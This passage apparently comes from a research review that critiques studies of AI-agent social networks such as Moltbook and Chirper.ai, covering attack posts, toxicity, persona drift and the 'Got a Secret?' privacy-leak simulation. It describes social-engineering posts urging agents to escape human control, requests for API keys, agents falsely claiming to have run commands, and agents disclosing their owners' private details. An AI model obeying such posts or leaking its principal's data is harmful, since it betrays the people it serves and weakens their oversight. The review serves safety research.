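Zhang and colleagues' keyword search found 15,915 matches for attacks, of which 61.5% were "API injection", 31.9% social engineering and 3.7% prompt injection. Social engineering here means persuasion, such as a post urging agents to free themselves from human control. They write that it "far outperforms" prompt injection, but their percentages show only that it was more common, because they did not measure how often either kind of attack worked. Keyword searches also find open appeals to "awakening" more easily than hidden instructions, which are written to avoid detection.

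### How other agents responded

The claim that persuasion works best is based on votes. Zhang and colleagues found that attack posts had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for other posts, and that the four highest-scoring posts on the site, with between 586,000 and 731,000 points each, were all social engineering.

Those scores are poor evidence that agents were persuaded. EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan wrote three of the four posts, and Li found that they were among four accounts that once produced 32% of all comments. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes all four accounts to one operator, although their comments were more varied than usual, which counts somewhat against this. The voting system was also easy to cheat. Another post in the same dataset described a flaw in it and included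 working code that sent 50 votes at once.

Written replies are more informative. Zhang and colleagues classified 17.0% of the replies to attacks as philosophical engagement, 7.5% as defensive and 4.9% as compliant, with most of the rest neutral. They conclude that agents trained to be thoughtful treat attacks as interesting ideas. This may be true, but they do not report how often agents reply philosophically to ordinary posts. Canned text could also account for much of the result, because 51% of all comments were exact copies of others. One contemplative passage from an account called botcrong appeared 10,637 times. The "compliant" label describes only the wording of a reply, so it can include agents that falsely claim to have run a command and miss agents that run one without replying.

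There is some evidence that agents correct one another. Manik and Wang sorted 5,712 comments by keyword and found that posts with action-inducing words drew a larger share of cautionary replies, while insults stayed rare. They interpret this as agents policing risky advice. A simpler explanation is that posts with instructions are more often about software and security, where words like "unsafe" and "risky" are common. Keyword sorting would also count a reply that agrees with a warning ("yes, that plugin is unsafe") as a correction. Still, *MoltNet* (2026) also reports that agents object in words when others break a community's norms, and the agents that replied to the leaked credential described earlier gave sound advice.

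Votes do less to discourage harm. Jiang and colleagues found that a post daring agents to run a command from the internet was among the ten most downvoted, but it had only 100 downvotes. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' larger sample, only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received any downvotes.

Harmful comments also tend to appear under harmful posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 30% of toxic comments were replies to toxic posts. Because the other 70% were not, they infer that a comment's tone depends more on the commenter than on the post. But only about 3% of all their items were toxic, so 30% is far more than would be expected by chance. The agents may have been following the tone of the thread, as the conformity theory predicts. Alternatively, heated subjects may attract heated accounts, or one operator may have written both the posts and the replies.

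### Whose behaviour the record shows

A scam post on Moltbook can originate in different ways. A person or a simple script may have sent the text straight to the site, in which case it isn't evidence of how a language model behaves. An owner may have told an agent to write it, which would be evidence that the model follows harmful instructions from its owner. Or the agent may have written it unprompted after reading other agents' posts. Only this last case could be an effect of the network, but the published text might be identical in all three.

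People could easily post text to Moltbook directly in early 2026. Li cites a report by 404 Media that an exposed database let outsiders post as any agent until the site fixed the problem in early February. The puzzle meant to keep humans out didn't prevent direct posting either, since a person could solve it or have a language model do so. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that after the site extended its puzzles to new posts on 25 February, the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% within a week, although the same update loosened the rules on following other accounts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that the most active account in its data published 6,384 posts in 15 days, and acknowledges that nobody checked whether all the accounts were non-human.

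Many accounts also shared an operator. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or numbered names, in 3,734 agents (13.7% of their sample). One family of names had 141 variants. In another case, 136 accounts published the same command for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times. It would be badly misleading to treat these accounts as 136 independent agents that all learned the same bad behavior.

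Owners' instructions are harder to detect than mass posting. An owner can use a persona file to instruct an agent to promote a coin, preach a religion or insult everyone it meets, but outsiders see only the posts. These hidden instructions are the main subject of *Behind the Prompt*. Zhang and colleagues found an indirect sign of human direction in the timing of activity, which peaked during North American and European business hours. They infer that people were running most agents interactively, though some of those agents may have run on laptops that their owners closed at night.

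Li's timing method, the main attempt to separate autonomous from human-influenced posting, divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. If the gaps are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, the average is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.6, so the ratio is 0.16 and the account counts as autonomous. Gaps of 1, 1, 2, 1 and 15 hours, which might occur if the owner played with the agent for an evening and came back the next day, also average 4 hours, but the ratio is 1.4, well above the threshold of 1 for human influence.

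The site disrupted agents' timing twice during Li's 14 days. It was offline for about 44 hours until 3 February. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours between posts and one gap of 44 hours would have a ratio above 1.4 with no human involved. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found, in archived copies of the site's instructions, that on 5 February Moltbook began telling agents to visit every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. An agent that obeyed and posted on each visit would also look irregular. Li describes a calculation that uses all the gaps between an author's posts, so the finding that 54.8% of classifiable agents were human-influenced may be much too high. The method also leaves out the 82% of authors who posted fewer than five times.

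Li treats the outage as a test of the method because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. In the first six hours after the outage, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, against 36.9% overall. But the 36.9% matches Li's earlier, smaller sample, and the comparable share in the larger sample is 54.8%. The outage also left a long gap in the record of every account that posted both before and after it. Elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that the autonomous agents resumed first, which contradicts the test. In the first version of the study, irregular accounts also had more promotional posts and more disposable owner profiles, which supported the method, but those associations disappeared in the larger sample.

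The findings about viral threads have similar problems. For each of six themes, Li searched for the earliest post with certain keywords and examined its author's timing. The earliest matching posts on consciousness, the lobster religion and cryptocurrency promotion came from accounts with irregular timing. The first anti-human post came from an account with a ratio of 0.88, in the ambiguous range. "My human" was a phrase from Moltbook's own instructions, and the origin of the secret-language theme remained unclear. However, the earliest post containing "consciousness" was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, so the first account to use a keyword did not necessarily start the trend.

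Li adds that anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts before the outage to 0.06% afterwards, and concludes that it had depended on human effort. That is plausible, but tens of thousands of new agents joined in the same period, and their posts would have reduced the share of any older theme. There is strong evidence that people directed much of Moltbook's early activity, especially the floods and the numbered accounts, but it is still unknown how much of the remaining activity they directed.

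### Why a count of harmful posts cannot show degradation

These studies do show that agents on Moltbook were exposed to harmful material. *When Agents Talk* found that 1.48% of posts were malicious. At that rate, an agent that read 25 randomly chosen posts would have a 31% chance of seeing at least one malicious post, and an agent that read 150 would have an 89% chance. Real feeds are not random, so the true figures could be higher or lower. The exposure is reason enough for owners to be cautious about letting an agent with access to private files browse the site, whoever wrote the posts.

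A count of harmful posts can't show degradation, because that requires knowing how the same agents behaved before they joined. Suppose 100 agents write ten posts each and 180 of the 1,000 posts are harmful. The network might have had no effect, if 18 of the agents belong to scammers and post nothing but scams, as their owners intended from the start. Or it could have made every agent nine times as likely to write harmful text, if all 100 did so 2% of the time when they worked alone and now do so 18% of the time.

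Grouping the posts by account would separate these two cases, but it would not rule out that the 18 scammers were harmless assistants that learned to scam on Moltbook. Ruling that out would have required testing the agents before they joined, which none of these studies did. *When Agents Talk* says it does not try to measure changes in behaviour. Testing the same models now would not replace those earlier tests, because the owners' persona files and the agents' memories are not public.

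The public record also omits much of the behaviour needed to measure safety. An agent that reads a request for its API key and ignores it has behaved safely but leaves no trace on the site. An agent that runs a malicious command on its owner's computer may also leave no trace there. Two populations of agents could therefore produce the same public posts even if one behaved less safely than the other.

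## Whether agents on live networks change as they take part

Researchers have to follow the same accounts over time to find out whether taking part changes an agent. Several teams have done this on Moltbook and on the older network Chirper.ai. They mostly measured what agents wrote about or how rude they were, which gives little evidence of whether agents kept secrets or refused harmful requests. On Moltbook, agents strayed from their stated interests but showed little sign of learning from one another. On Chirper.ai, connected agents grew more alike over a year and rude posts drew rude replies, but something other than mutual influence could explain both findings.

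### Drift from the stated persona

*MoltNet* covers 148,335 agents on Moltbook from 27 January to 28 February. Its main evidence of change comes from comparing what agents wrote with the short descriptions in their public profiles, such as "a research assistant who loves birds". The researchers compared the embedding of each post and comment (the numbers that represent its meaning) with the embedding of the agent's description. They used cosine similarity, which approaches 1 as two texts get closer in meaning.

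Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity between their descriptions and what they wrote fell slightly, from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. Even on the first day, agents' descriptions barely predicted what they wrote, since posts and comments paired with the descriptions of random agents had a median similarity of 0.491. Zerhoudi and colleagues similarly found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched the topic of their profile.

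The fall may have causes other than the influence of other agents. New agents often begin by introducing themselves, and so repeat much of their description. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,847 agents in the site's introductions forum. In the *MoltNet* dataset, 57% of posts are automated commands for a token called mbc-20, and most of those were posted on one day, 9 February. An agent that introduced itself and then spent a day minting tokens would show strong drift, and the selection rules for the drift analysis do not exclude such posts.

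### Whether agents respond to votes and to one another

*MoltNet* argues that upvotes push agents away from their personas. For 9,214 agents, the researchers compared posts from before and after the agent's highest-scoring post. The posts' average similarity to the agent's persona description fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and it fell for 71% of agents. But the researchers didn't make the same comparison around other posts from the middle of each agent's history, so the drop could reflect a decline that happens over time regardless of upvotes.

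The researchers also infer that upvotes make agents post more. The agents with the highest karma, Moltbook's running total of approval, made about 60% of their posts after their top-scoring one, compared with about 35% for agents with little karma. Some of this gap would appear even if votes had no effect. If an agent writes three posts and each is equally likely to score highest, on average a third of its posts will come after the top one. For an agent with four posts, the median on Moltbook, the figure is 37.5%. The low-karma agents' 35% is therefore about what we would expect if they ignored votes. The 60% is harder to explain this way, because the average for agents that ignore votes can't exceed 50%. However, older posts have had longer to collect votes, which could also raise the figure.

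*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, from the University of Maryland and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has a better test of the effect of votes. The researchers divided each agent's history into groups of about ten consecutive posts. They took the top and bottom 30% of each group by score, then checked whether the next group was closer in meaning to the high-scoring posts than to the low-scoring ones. Randomly shuffling the scores gave nearly the same results, so they found no sign that agents wrote more of what had earned votes.

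The team tested direct contact similarly. When an agent commented on a post, they compared that post with roughly 20 posts the agent had written before the comment and 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer to it than the earlier ones, and random posts from the same day gave the same result. They also split the posts of agents with at least ten into an early and a late half. Most agents had changed modestly, each in its own direction, and they were as likely to move away from the site's average content as towards it.

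Most of this is compatible with *MoltNet*, because the two studies measure different things. *MoltNet* measures how far an agent moves from its own description, which is a fixed starting point. The Maryland team measured whether agents moved towards popular posts, a post they had commented on, or the average of the whole site. If agents drift in random directions, they all get further from their descriptions without becoming more alike. The two studies' results on votes do conflict, and the Maryland result is more convincing because of the shuffled comparison.

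Still, the finding of inertia has limits. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 53.9% of posts received no upvotes, so many "high-scoring" and "low-scoring" posts probably differed by a point or not at all, and agents had little feedback to learn from. The test of comments requires about 40 posts from one agent, ten times the median. The study also appeared only three weeks after Moltbook opened.

A later study, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), did find a change that comes with age. It followed groups of agents that had joined three weeks apart. In every group, each agent's posts became less varied over its first weeks, and because this happened on different dates for each group, no single event on the site can explain it. After a platform-wide break, variety rose in all the groups at once, so that rise did not come from experience. Agents that become repetitive aren't necessarily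 influencing one another, though, since an agent that keeps rereading its own notes could get stuck on a few subjects by itself.

### Why persona drift is not a loss of safety

How far an agent's posts drift from its profile does not measure how much harm the agent does. An agent whose profile mentions birds has drifted a long way if it now posts about databases, but this harms nobody. A scam agent that promotes the same coin every day has not drifted at all if its profile also promotes that coin.

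Embeddings are also poor at detecting unsafe behaviour, because they mainly capture topic. "Always share your API key" and "never share your API key" get similar embeddings, although only the first is dangerous advice. Averaging makes this worse. If an agent reveals its owner's address in one post out of 200, that post makes up only 0.5% of the average, and the drift score will hardly change. So an agent could become much less safe while its measured persona stayed almost the same.

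Outsiders cannot measure how far an agent drifts from its persona file, because the file is not public and the profile description is a separate text. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) attributes the inertia of Moltbook agents mainly to the persona file. If that is right, other agents' posts have little direct effect, but an edit to the file could change behaviour a great deal.

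### Hostility within threads

Studies of hostility are somewhat more relevant to safety. *MoltNet* used a language model to label posts and comments as hostile if they attacked another agent. Under hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. When an early comment was hostile, 25.9% of the replies that followed were too, compared with 11.1% otherwise. However, most hostile comments got no reply, and the replies they did get were mostly neutral.

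Data from a longer period support the same conclusion. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, used a sentiment classifier on 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from Moltbook's first 100 days. Negative posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. About 30% of replies to negative texts were negative and 53% were neutral, while 20% of all comments were negative. They found little sign that negative posts on one day led to negative comments on the next.

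If hostile posts do cause hostile replies, the effect seems to be a step up in hostility that lasts only while the thread is in the agent's prompt. These numbers give no evidence that agents stay more hostile afterwards. Hostile threads may also attract accounts that are already quarrelsome, which is a bigger problem for the research on Chirper.ai.

### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai resembles Twitter, but all its accounts are language models. A person gives each agent a backstory, and the agent chooses its own actions and keeps a memory of them. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million English posts that 32,000 of these agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024, a much longer period than any record from Moltbook covers.

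As on Moltbook, agents' posts came to resemble their backstories less over time. The agents also appeared to become more alike, which was not the case on Moltbook. Agents tended to follow others that already wrote like them, so Hashemi and Macy measured how similarity changed after one agent began following another. It grew sixfold over a year. It also grew among 4,805 agents without backstories, so shared backstories cannot fully explain the increase.

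Connected agents may have grown more alike because they influenced each other, and agents with a year of memories would plausibly show more of this influence than agents with three weeks on Moltbook. But the calculation follows only connected pairs, so it does not show whether agents that had never met also grew more alike. They would have if Chirper.ai switched many agents to the same new model during the year. The posts also became easier for software to recognise as AI-generated. Hashemi and Macy think this may come from contact with peers, though a change of model could have the same effect. They call their study descriptive and do not claim to have established causes.

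Another of their results suggests that any influence was modest. They trained a classifier to predict whether an agent's posts were favourable or hostile to humans. It scored 80 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, when given only the agent's backstory. Adding the posts and opinions of connected agents raised the score only to 83, and some of that gain may come from agents following others like themselves.

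Hashemi and Macy found that 31% of agents had written at least one toxic post, but they do not report a rising rate of toxicity. They also measured how strongly toxic agents preferred to follow each other, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (complete separation). The score was 0.064, about half the value in comparable human networks, so toxic agents did not form a closed group.

One experiment suggests that an agent's prompt matters at least as much as its history. Hashemi and Macy asked 500 agents that had posted toxic content before whether they would share the same post again. Half were first told to consider what harm the post might do, and they were 43% less willing to share it than the rest. The experiment measured only what the agents said they would do, but it shows that their history of toxic posting did not fully determine their answers.

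### Toxic posts and toxic replies

In *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026) studied the link between exposure and toxicity directly. Their data covers about 75,000 Chirper.ai agents and about 8 million texts, limited to English. They counted a text as toxic if an automatic classifier scored it in the top 10%, and a fixed score cut-off gave the same findings.

The researchers defined exposure narrowly, counting an agent as exposed to a post only if it commented on that post. They did this because Chirper.ai does not document which posts it shows to which agents, and the accounts an agent followed did not predict what it interacted with.

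Agents with more toxic exposure reportedly wrote more toxic replies. The number of toxic posts an agent had answered correlated with its number of toxic replies at 0.749, but the number of *non-toxic* posts it had answered correlated almost as strongly, at 0.745. Both figures probably reflect how much an agent comments, since an agent that comments more tends to answer more posts of both kinds and write more toxic replies.

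The finding about repeated exposure has a related problem. Coppolillo and colleagues plot the probability of a toxic reply against the number of posts an agent has answered. The curve rises steadily and reaches 1 at about 150 posts. They conclude that cumulative exposure amplifies the risk. The curve is cumulative, however, so it would rise even if the agents never changed. Suppose an agent has a constant 3% chance of being toxic in each comment. The chance that it has been toxic at least once is then

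1 − 0.97^*n*

after *n* comments, which is 26% after 10 comments, 78% after 50 and 99% after 150. To detect a trend, one would have to compare the share of toxic comments among an agent's first 50 with the share among its next 50.

The same objection applies to the audit's finding that a classifier could predict with 87% accuracy whether an agent had ever written a toxic reply, using only the number of toxic posts it had answered. Always guessing "yes" would be right 61% of the time. Much of the improvement over that could reflect how active the agent was, because an agent that answers many toxic posts has many chances to write a toxic reply.

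The difference between kinds of exposure is more informative. For the same number of posts answered, agents were significantly more likely to write toxic replies after toxic posts than after non-toxic ones. Extremely toxic posts did not have a significantly greater effect than moderately toxic ones. This fits a level shift in which agents match the tone of the posts they answer.

The link between exposure and toxic replies could also arise because toxic agents choose toxic threads. An agent with a combative political persona may skip harmless posts and answer insults. It would then have high "exposure" and many toxic replies even if the insults had no effect on it. Because the audit counts only posts that agents chose to answer, its measure of exposure depends on those choices. This is a general problem with observational data. Li and colleagues cite a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that such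 data usually cannot separate influence from the tendency of similar individuals to seek each other out.

Coppolillo and colleagues used a Gemini model to judge the agents' prompts and found that about 68% of the agents with toxic replies had no explicit instruction to be toxic. Explicit instructions therefore don't explain most of these cases, but the agents may still have been prone to toxicity from the start. A persona can be combative without asking for hate speech, and some underlying models are more likely than others to produce toxic replies when provoked. Nearly half of the site's text came from the open model Nous-Capybara and another third from GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the rates may not carry over to 2026 models. The audit also doesn't show whether an agent recovers after a period of harmless posts, so we can't tell whether the change lasts.

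### Six changes to Moltbook's rules

Changes to Moltbook's instructions to agents have allowed something closer to experiments. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of the instructions and found six changes over the 40 days they studied. They compared agents' behaviour in the week before and the week after each change, though the period after the last one was only four days.

| Date | Change | Before and after |
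|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes, previously every few hours | Posts that got any comment: 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Caps on activity in an agent's first 24 hours | First-day posts and comments per new agent: 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum | Such posts there per day: 24,055 to 4,167 |
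| 25 February | Puzzle before a post becomes visible, looser rules on following | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629 |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with advice against posting just because time has passed | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616 |

The cryptocurrency ban is the clearest case of an effect that faded. Cryptocurrency posts rose from 15.1% of the main forum in the week before 25 February to 53.1% in the week after, a higher share than before the ban. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that promoters got round the new puzzles or exploited the looser rules on following.

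The ban may have had little effect. Daily cryptocurrency posts fell by 83% when it came in, but their share of all posts in the forum only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that total posting fell by about 80%. The week before the ban included a very large surge of posts on 11 and 12 February, and most of the drop was probably due to the end of that surge.

The effect of the caps on new agents is also less clear than it looks. The caps allowed 20 comments on the first day, so they do not explain why the average new agent went from about 29 comments to 0.4. The number of new agents almost tripled at the same time, and an influx of accounts that only posted would produce this pattern.

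The data from Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that agents tend to do what is in the checklist they execute. A reference file had long mentioned upvoting, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only after upvoting became a step in the checklist, and then only slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%. The researchers' own conclusion, that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not, is less well supported. It fits their data only partly, since they attribute the halving of posts in March to a sentence of advice.

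For the question of degradation, these results are mainly useful as a warning. Someone who saw spam rise after 25 February without knowing about the rule change could easily conclude that agents were corrupting one another.

### How turnover and upgrades can create or hide a trend

Moltbook's population changes even faster than its rules. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found a median of 2.48 minutes between the first and last actions of 15,082 early accounts, and only 13% were still active after three days. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had gone silent by the end of the 40-day study period.

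Turnover on this scale can hide a real change in agents' behavior as well as create the appearance of one. In the invented example below, careful agents initially act unsafely on 1% of risky occasions and reckless agents on 20%. Every agent faces the same number of risky occasions.

| | Careful agents | Reckless agents | Rate for the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 at 1% | 100 at 20% | 2.9% |
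| Most careful agents leave, nobody changes | 300 at 1% | 100 at 20% | 5.8% |
| Most reckless agents leave, everyone else gets twice as bad | 900 at 2% | 25 at 40% | 3.0% |

In the second row, the site's rate doubles although no agent has become less safe. In the third row, the rate barely changes even though every remaining agent has become twice as dangerous.

A few accounts can have a similar effect on real data. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' corpus, ten authors out of 30,528 wrote 20.5% of the content labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious. Removing everything those ten wrote would lower the share of content with those labels from 27.6% to about 25%.

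There is direct evidence that turnover, meaning which agents arrive and which stay, produces trends on Moltbook. Li and colleagues studied 42 of its communities over 18 weeks and found that posts in 12 of them became significantly more alike. When they repeated the analysis with only the agents that had been active in at least ten of those weeks, none of the 12 still showed a significant increase in similarity.

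Li and colleagues explain the arrivals as self-selection, because an agent's first post already resembled its chosen community (0.47 on the similarity scale, against 0.34 for a random other community). But an agent may read a forum before first posting there, and the posts in its prompt could shape that first post. This change would be immediate, so a search for gradual change among long-standing members could not detect it.

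Following the same agents over time avoids the problem of a changing population, but not that of changing rules, which affect every agent at once. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* compares new and old agents in the same week, which helps with the second problem. Neither method accounts for model changes. If an owner moves an agent to a safer model during the study, the improvement can cancel out a real decline, and a move to a cheaper model can look like a decline caused by the network. Only 1.5% of Moltbook agents name their model in their profile, so outside researchers usually cannot tell when an agent has changed models.

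## A simulated network that measured leaks of private information

On Moltbook, outsiders don't know what an agent has been told about its owner, so they usually can't tell whether a post reveals a real secret. Accounts also stop posting, and owners change models without announcing it. A simulated network avoids these problems because the researchers invent every secret, choose every model and keep the same agents throughout. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) built a network modelled on Moltbook and counted how often agents revealed private details about the fictional people they worked for.

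The conference that accepted the paper first listed it as *Does Safety Molt?* and summarised it as showing that safety "degrades substantially" in social environments. The results are strong evidence that leaks depend on where an agent is and what its owner has told it, but weak evidence that agents leak more the longer they take part.

### How the network worked

The agents' personalities came from Moltbook. The team took 6,105 early posts and used GPT-5-mini to pick out the 2,533 in which an agent introduced itself. Each introduction became a persona with a name, habits, favourite communities and a typical vocabulary. A program generated a name, address, date of birth, phone number and credit score for each agent's fictional owner, and GPT-5-mini expanded these into a profile of about 97 facts covering health, money, legal trouble, work and six other areas.

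About a third of the agents ran on each of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. On each of 25 simulated days, a scheduler activated some of them. Each activated agent received a prompt containing its persona, its owner's whole profile, its memory file and instructions for the site. It could then browse 124 communities, vote, post, reply and edit its memory until it stopped or ran out of tool calls. All the agents shared one database, so an agent could read what another had written moments earlier.

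Together they wrote 29,945 posts and 81,264 replies, or 111,209 items. About 2,500 of these, 2.2%, leaked something.

The experiment covered 25 days, but only 20% of agents were active on a given day, according to the *Got a Secret?* project page. The average agent therefore had about five sessions and wrote about nine items in each.

### What counted as a leak

Priyanshu and colleagues define a leak using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Under this theory, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information belongs to, regardless of how secret or harmless the information is. For example, a patient can properly tell a doctor about a diagnosis during a check-up, but the doctor would violate the patient's privacy by passing it on to the patient's employer.

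Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, list five things one must specify before judging such a case: who sends the information, whom it is about, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what conditions the sender shares it. Changing any of them can change the judgment.

The team used GPT-5-nano as a model judge, a language model that labels text, to find the leaks. It received one post or reply at a time, along with the author's full profile, and marked which of ten domains the text revealed information about. It did not receive the rest of the thread or any information about the community. Priyanshu and colleagues point out that this kept the group's habits from influencing the judge's labels.

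But a judge given only the profile and the post can't really apply contextual integrity, because that requires information about the setting. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) makes this point about any observer, human or computer. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu had already criticised eight of nine earlier studies for a similar shortcut, invoking contextual integrity but measuring something simpler, such as how much sensitive data a model gives away.

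The word "leak" covers very different things here. A post that gives the owner's first name and a post that describes the owner's depression each count as one leaking item. The largest category was general identity (1,496 items), followed by employment (921), scheduling (812) and mental health (767). Some items fell into several categories.

Priyanshu and colleagues argue that the surrounding community "redefines what appears locally appropriate". An agent that describes its owner in a thread where everyone does so has probably still violated the owner's privacy, even if the forum's norms allow it, because the information is about the owner, who never agreed to those norms. On that view the count is meaningful, but it measures disclosure without the owner's permission, and some owners wouldn't mind the milder cases.

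The judge's mistakes matter too, because leaks were rare. Wrongly flagging just 1% of harmless items would produce about 1,100 false leaks, almost half the total. The paper reports no comparison of the judge's decisions with human labels. Priyanshu and colleagues say that readers should treat their counts as an upper bound. That is sensible, but the true number could be higher, because they also acknowledge that the judge can miss leaks. According to the project page, a post counted as a leak only if it stated the whole value of an attribute, so one that gave the street but not the house number might not have been counted.

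### Where the leaks happened

The leak rate was below 2% in communities about memory and tools for agents, but above 16% in the introductions community. Mental health details appeared most often in communities for personal reflection and philosophy.

This is one of the study's more convincing results. The team generated the owners' profiles independently of the agents' personas, so the agents in the introductions community didn't have owners with unusually interesting lives. The agents had some choice about where to post, and perhaps the more talkative personas preferred introductions. Still, the obvious explanation is that an agent asked to introduce itself talks about the person it works for, while an agent discussing memory files has little reason to.

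Differences between communities can also look like change over time. New agents on Moltbook often start by introducing themselves. If they leak mostly in those first posts and then move on to technical forums, their leak rate will fall even if they have learned nothing about privacy. An agent that moved in the other direction would seem to get worse.

### Whether one leak leads to another

The paper's most striking claim is that one leak makes another more likely. Replies leaked private information 12.8% of the time when the message before them had leaked some, and 1.6% of the time when it hadn't. That is a ratio of 8, which the abstract and results both give. The introduction gives 5.1, which doesn't match the published rates and may be left over from an earlier draft.

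Priyanshu and colleagues interpret the difference as peer pressure, in which an agent sees another agent disclose something and concludes that disclosure is normal on the network. In an example they give that is consistent with this, a neutral opening post asked for nothing sensitive, but early replies mentioned a name, an age, an employer and health information, and later agents added details about family and personal history.

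But leaks would cluster even if agents ignored one another, as long as some threads invited personal details and others didn't. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls the general problem environmental confounding. Connected people tend to share surroundings, which can affect them all in the same way. In the invented example below, a reply's chance of leaking depends only on the type of thread.

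| | Threads that invite personal details | Other threads | All threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 8,000 | 92,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance that a reply leaks | 17% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Leaking replies | 1,360 | 460 | 1,820 |
| Leaking replies that directly follow a leak | 231 | 2 | 233 |

In this example, 233 of the 1,820 replies that follow a leak also leak (12.8%), compared with 1.6% of replies that follow a clean message. These rates match the published figures exactly, even though the example includes no contagion. The 17% rate is plausible, since the introductions community as a whole leaked at more than 16%.

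Even so, some of the real agents probably did follow the example of the previous reply, since language models tend to conform. But the comparison can't separate imitation from the effect of the topic. Priyanshu and colleagues say they controlled for the baseline leak rate, which appears to mean the rate for the whole site. The relevant baseline is the rate in the same community, or better still in the same thread. They also don't mention excluding cases where one agent wrote both replies, and an agent that leaks once may be prone to leaking.

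Even if the whole difference were due to imitation, it would account for few of the leaks. Most leaking replies came after a clean message, simply because nearly all messages were clean. If every reply had leaked at the 1.6% rate, the overall rate would have fallen only from 1.8% to 1.6%. (A leak further up the thread might also have some influence, which this calculation ignores.)

### One agent in a frozen network

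The second part of the study could have settled the question of imitation. The team saved a copy of the network as it stood after the 25 days, called a frozen platform, and put a single agent into it. The agent could read everything and write posts, but nobody answered because the other agents were no longer running.

The study tested seven models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and preview versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model acted as an agent for ten fictional people, one at a time, whose profiles came from an earlier privacy test called CIMemories. Each run was limited to 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tool calls. In half the runs, the agent was instructed not to disclose private information, and in half, it was subscribed to communities that matched its owner's interests.

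The team also planted posts in which a fictitious agent casually revealed details about its human. They gave each planted post 20% more upvotes than the most popular post in its community, so that agents sorting by popularity would see it. There were five levels:

| Level | Planted posts |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | One, in the busiest community |
| 3 | One in each of the three busiest communities |
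| 4 | One in each of the five busiest communities |
| 5 | One in every community |

Ten people, five levels, five limits and two on-off settings make 1,000 runs for each model and 7,000 in total.

This is a much better test of imitation than the thread comparison because the experimenters decided which agents would see the planted posts, so an agent's own interest in personal topics couldn't determine its exposure. A steady rise in leaks from level 1 to level 5 would be good evidence that agents copy disclosure, but the paper does not report leaks by level. It describes one extreme run in which an agent that had seen such posts leaked in 27 of its 29 posts and replies, but we can't tell from a single run what the same agent would have done without seeing them. The paper also gives no results for the matching communities.

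Level 1 has no planted posts, but it still contains the roughly 2,500 leaks from the live simulation, so it isn't free of social influence. Comparing it with level 5 would show the effect of adding prominent leaks to a forum that already had some.

### What a privacy instruction achieved

The team does report the effect of the privacy instruction, and the design is sound for this comparison because the team ran every combination of the other conditions both with and without the instruction. Each count below covers 500 runs.

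| Model | Leaks without the instruction | Leaks with the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,296 | 482 | −79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2,889 | 2,194 | −24% |
| GPT-4o | 2,624 | 2,102 | −20% |

GPT-5 followed the instruction far better than the other two, though it still leaked about once per run. The abstract says leakage stayed above 37.8% even with the instruction. The project page limits this claim to "most models" and describes GPT-5 as the only one with a large reduction.

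These figures are counts of leaking posts and replies, not rates, so they would also fall if the instruction simply made agents post less. An owner benefits from fewer leaks either way, but a lower count alone doesn't show that the agent has become more careful.

Priyanshu and colleagues conclude from the remaining leaks that agents can "go native", dropping their owner's rule in favour of the forum's customs. To show this, they would need to find that the instruction works less well when agents see more disclosure, but they don't report that comparison. Models also follow privacy instructions imperfectly outside forums. In *Loose Lips* (2026), Sharma, Hussain and colleagues studied conversations between two agents and found that a privacy prompt reduced leaks by about 61% on average. The prompt helped one small Qwen model a great deal but had little effect on the Llama models. *PrivacyBench*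 (2025) tested assistants that look things up in a user's files, and a similar prompt lowered leakage from as much as 26.56% of interactions to 5.12%.

So the instruction's partial failure may be due more to the models than to the network. The models in the frozen test are no longer the newest, but the weakness remains. In an example from *AgentCIScope* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was asked to send an update about a job candidate and unnecessarily told the hiring manager about a sensitive background check.

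### The comparison with isolated models

The abstract's first result is that privacy violations rise from 19.95% in isolation to 45.3% in a social setting. The two figures measure different things, so the difference between them can't be read as a large increase in violations.

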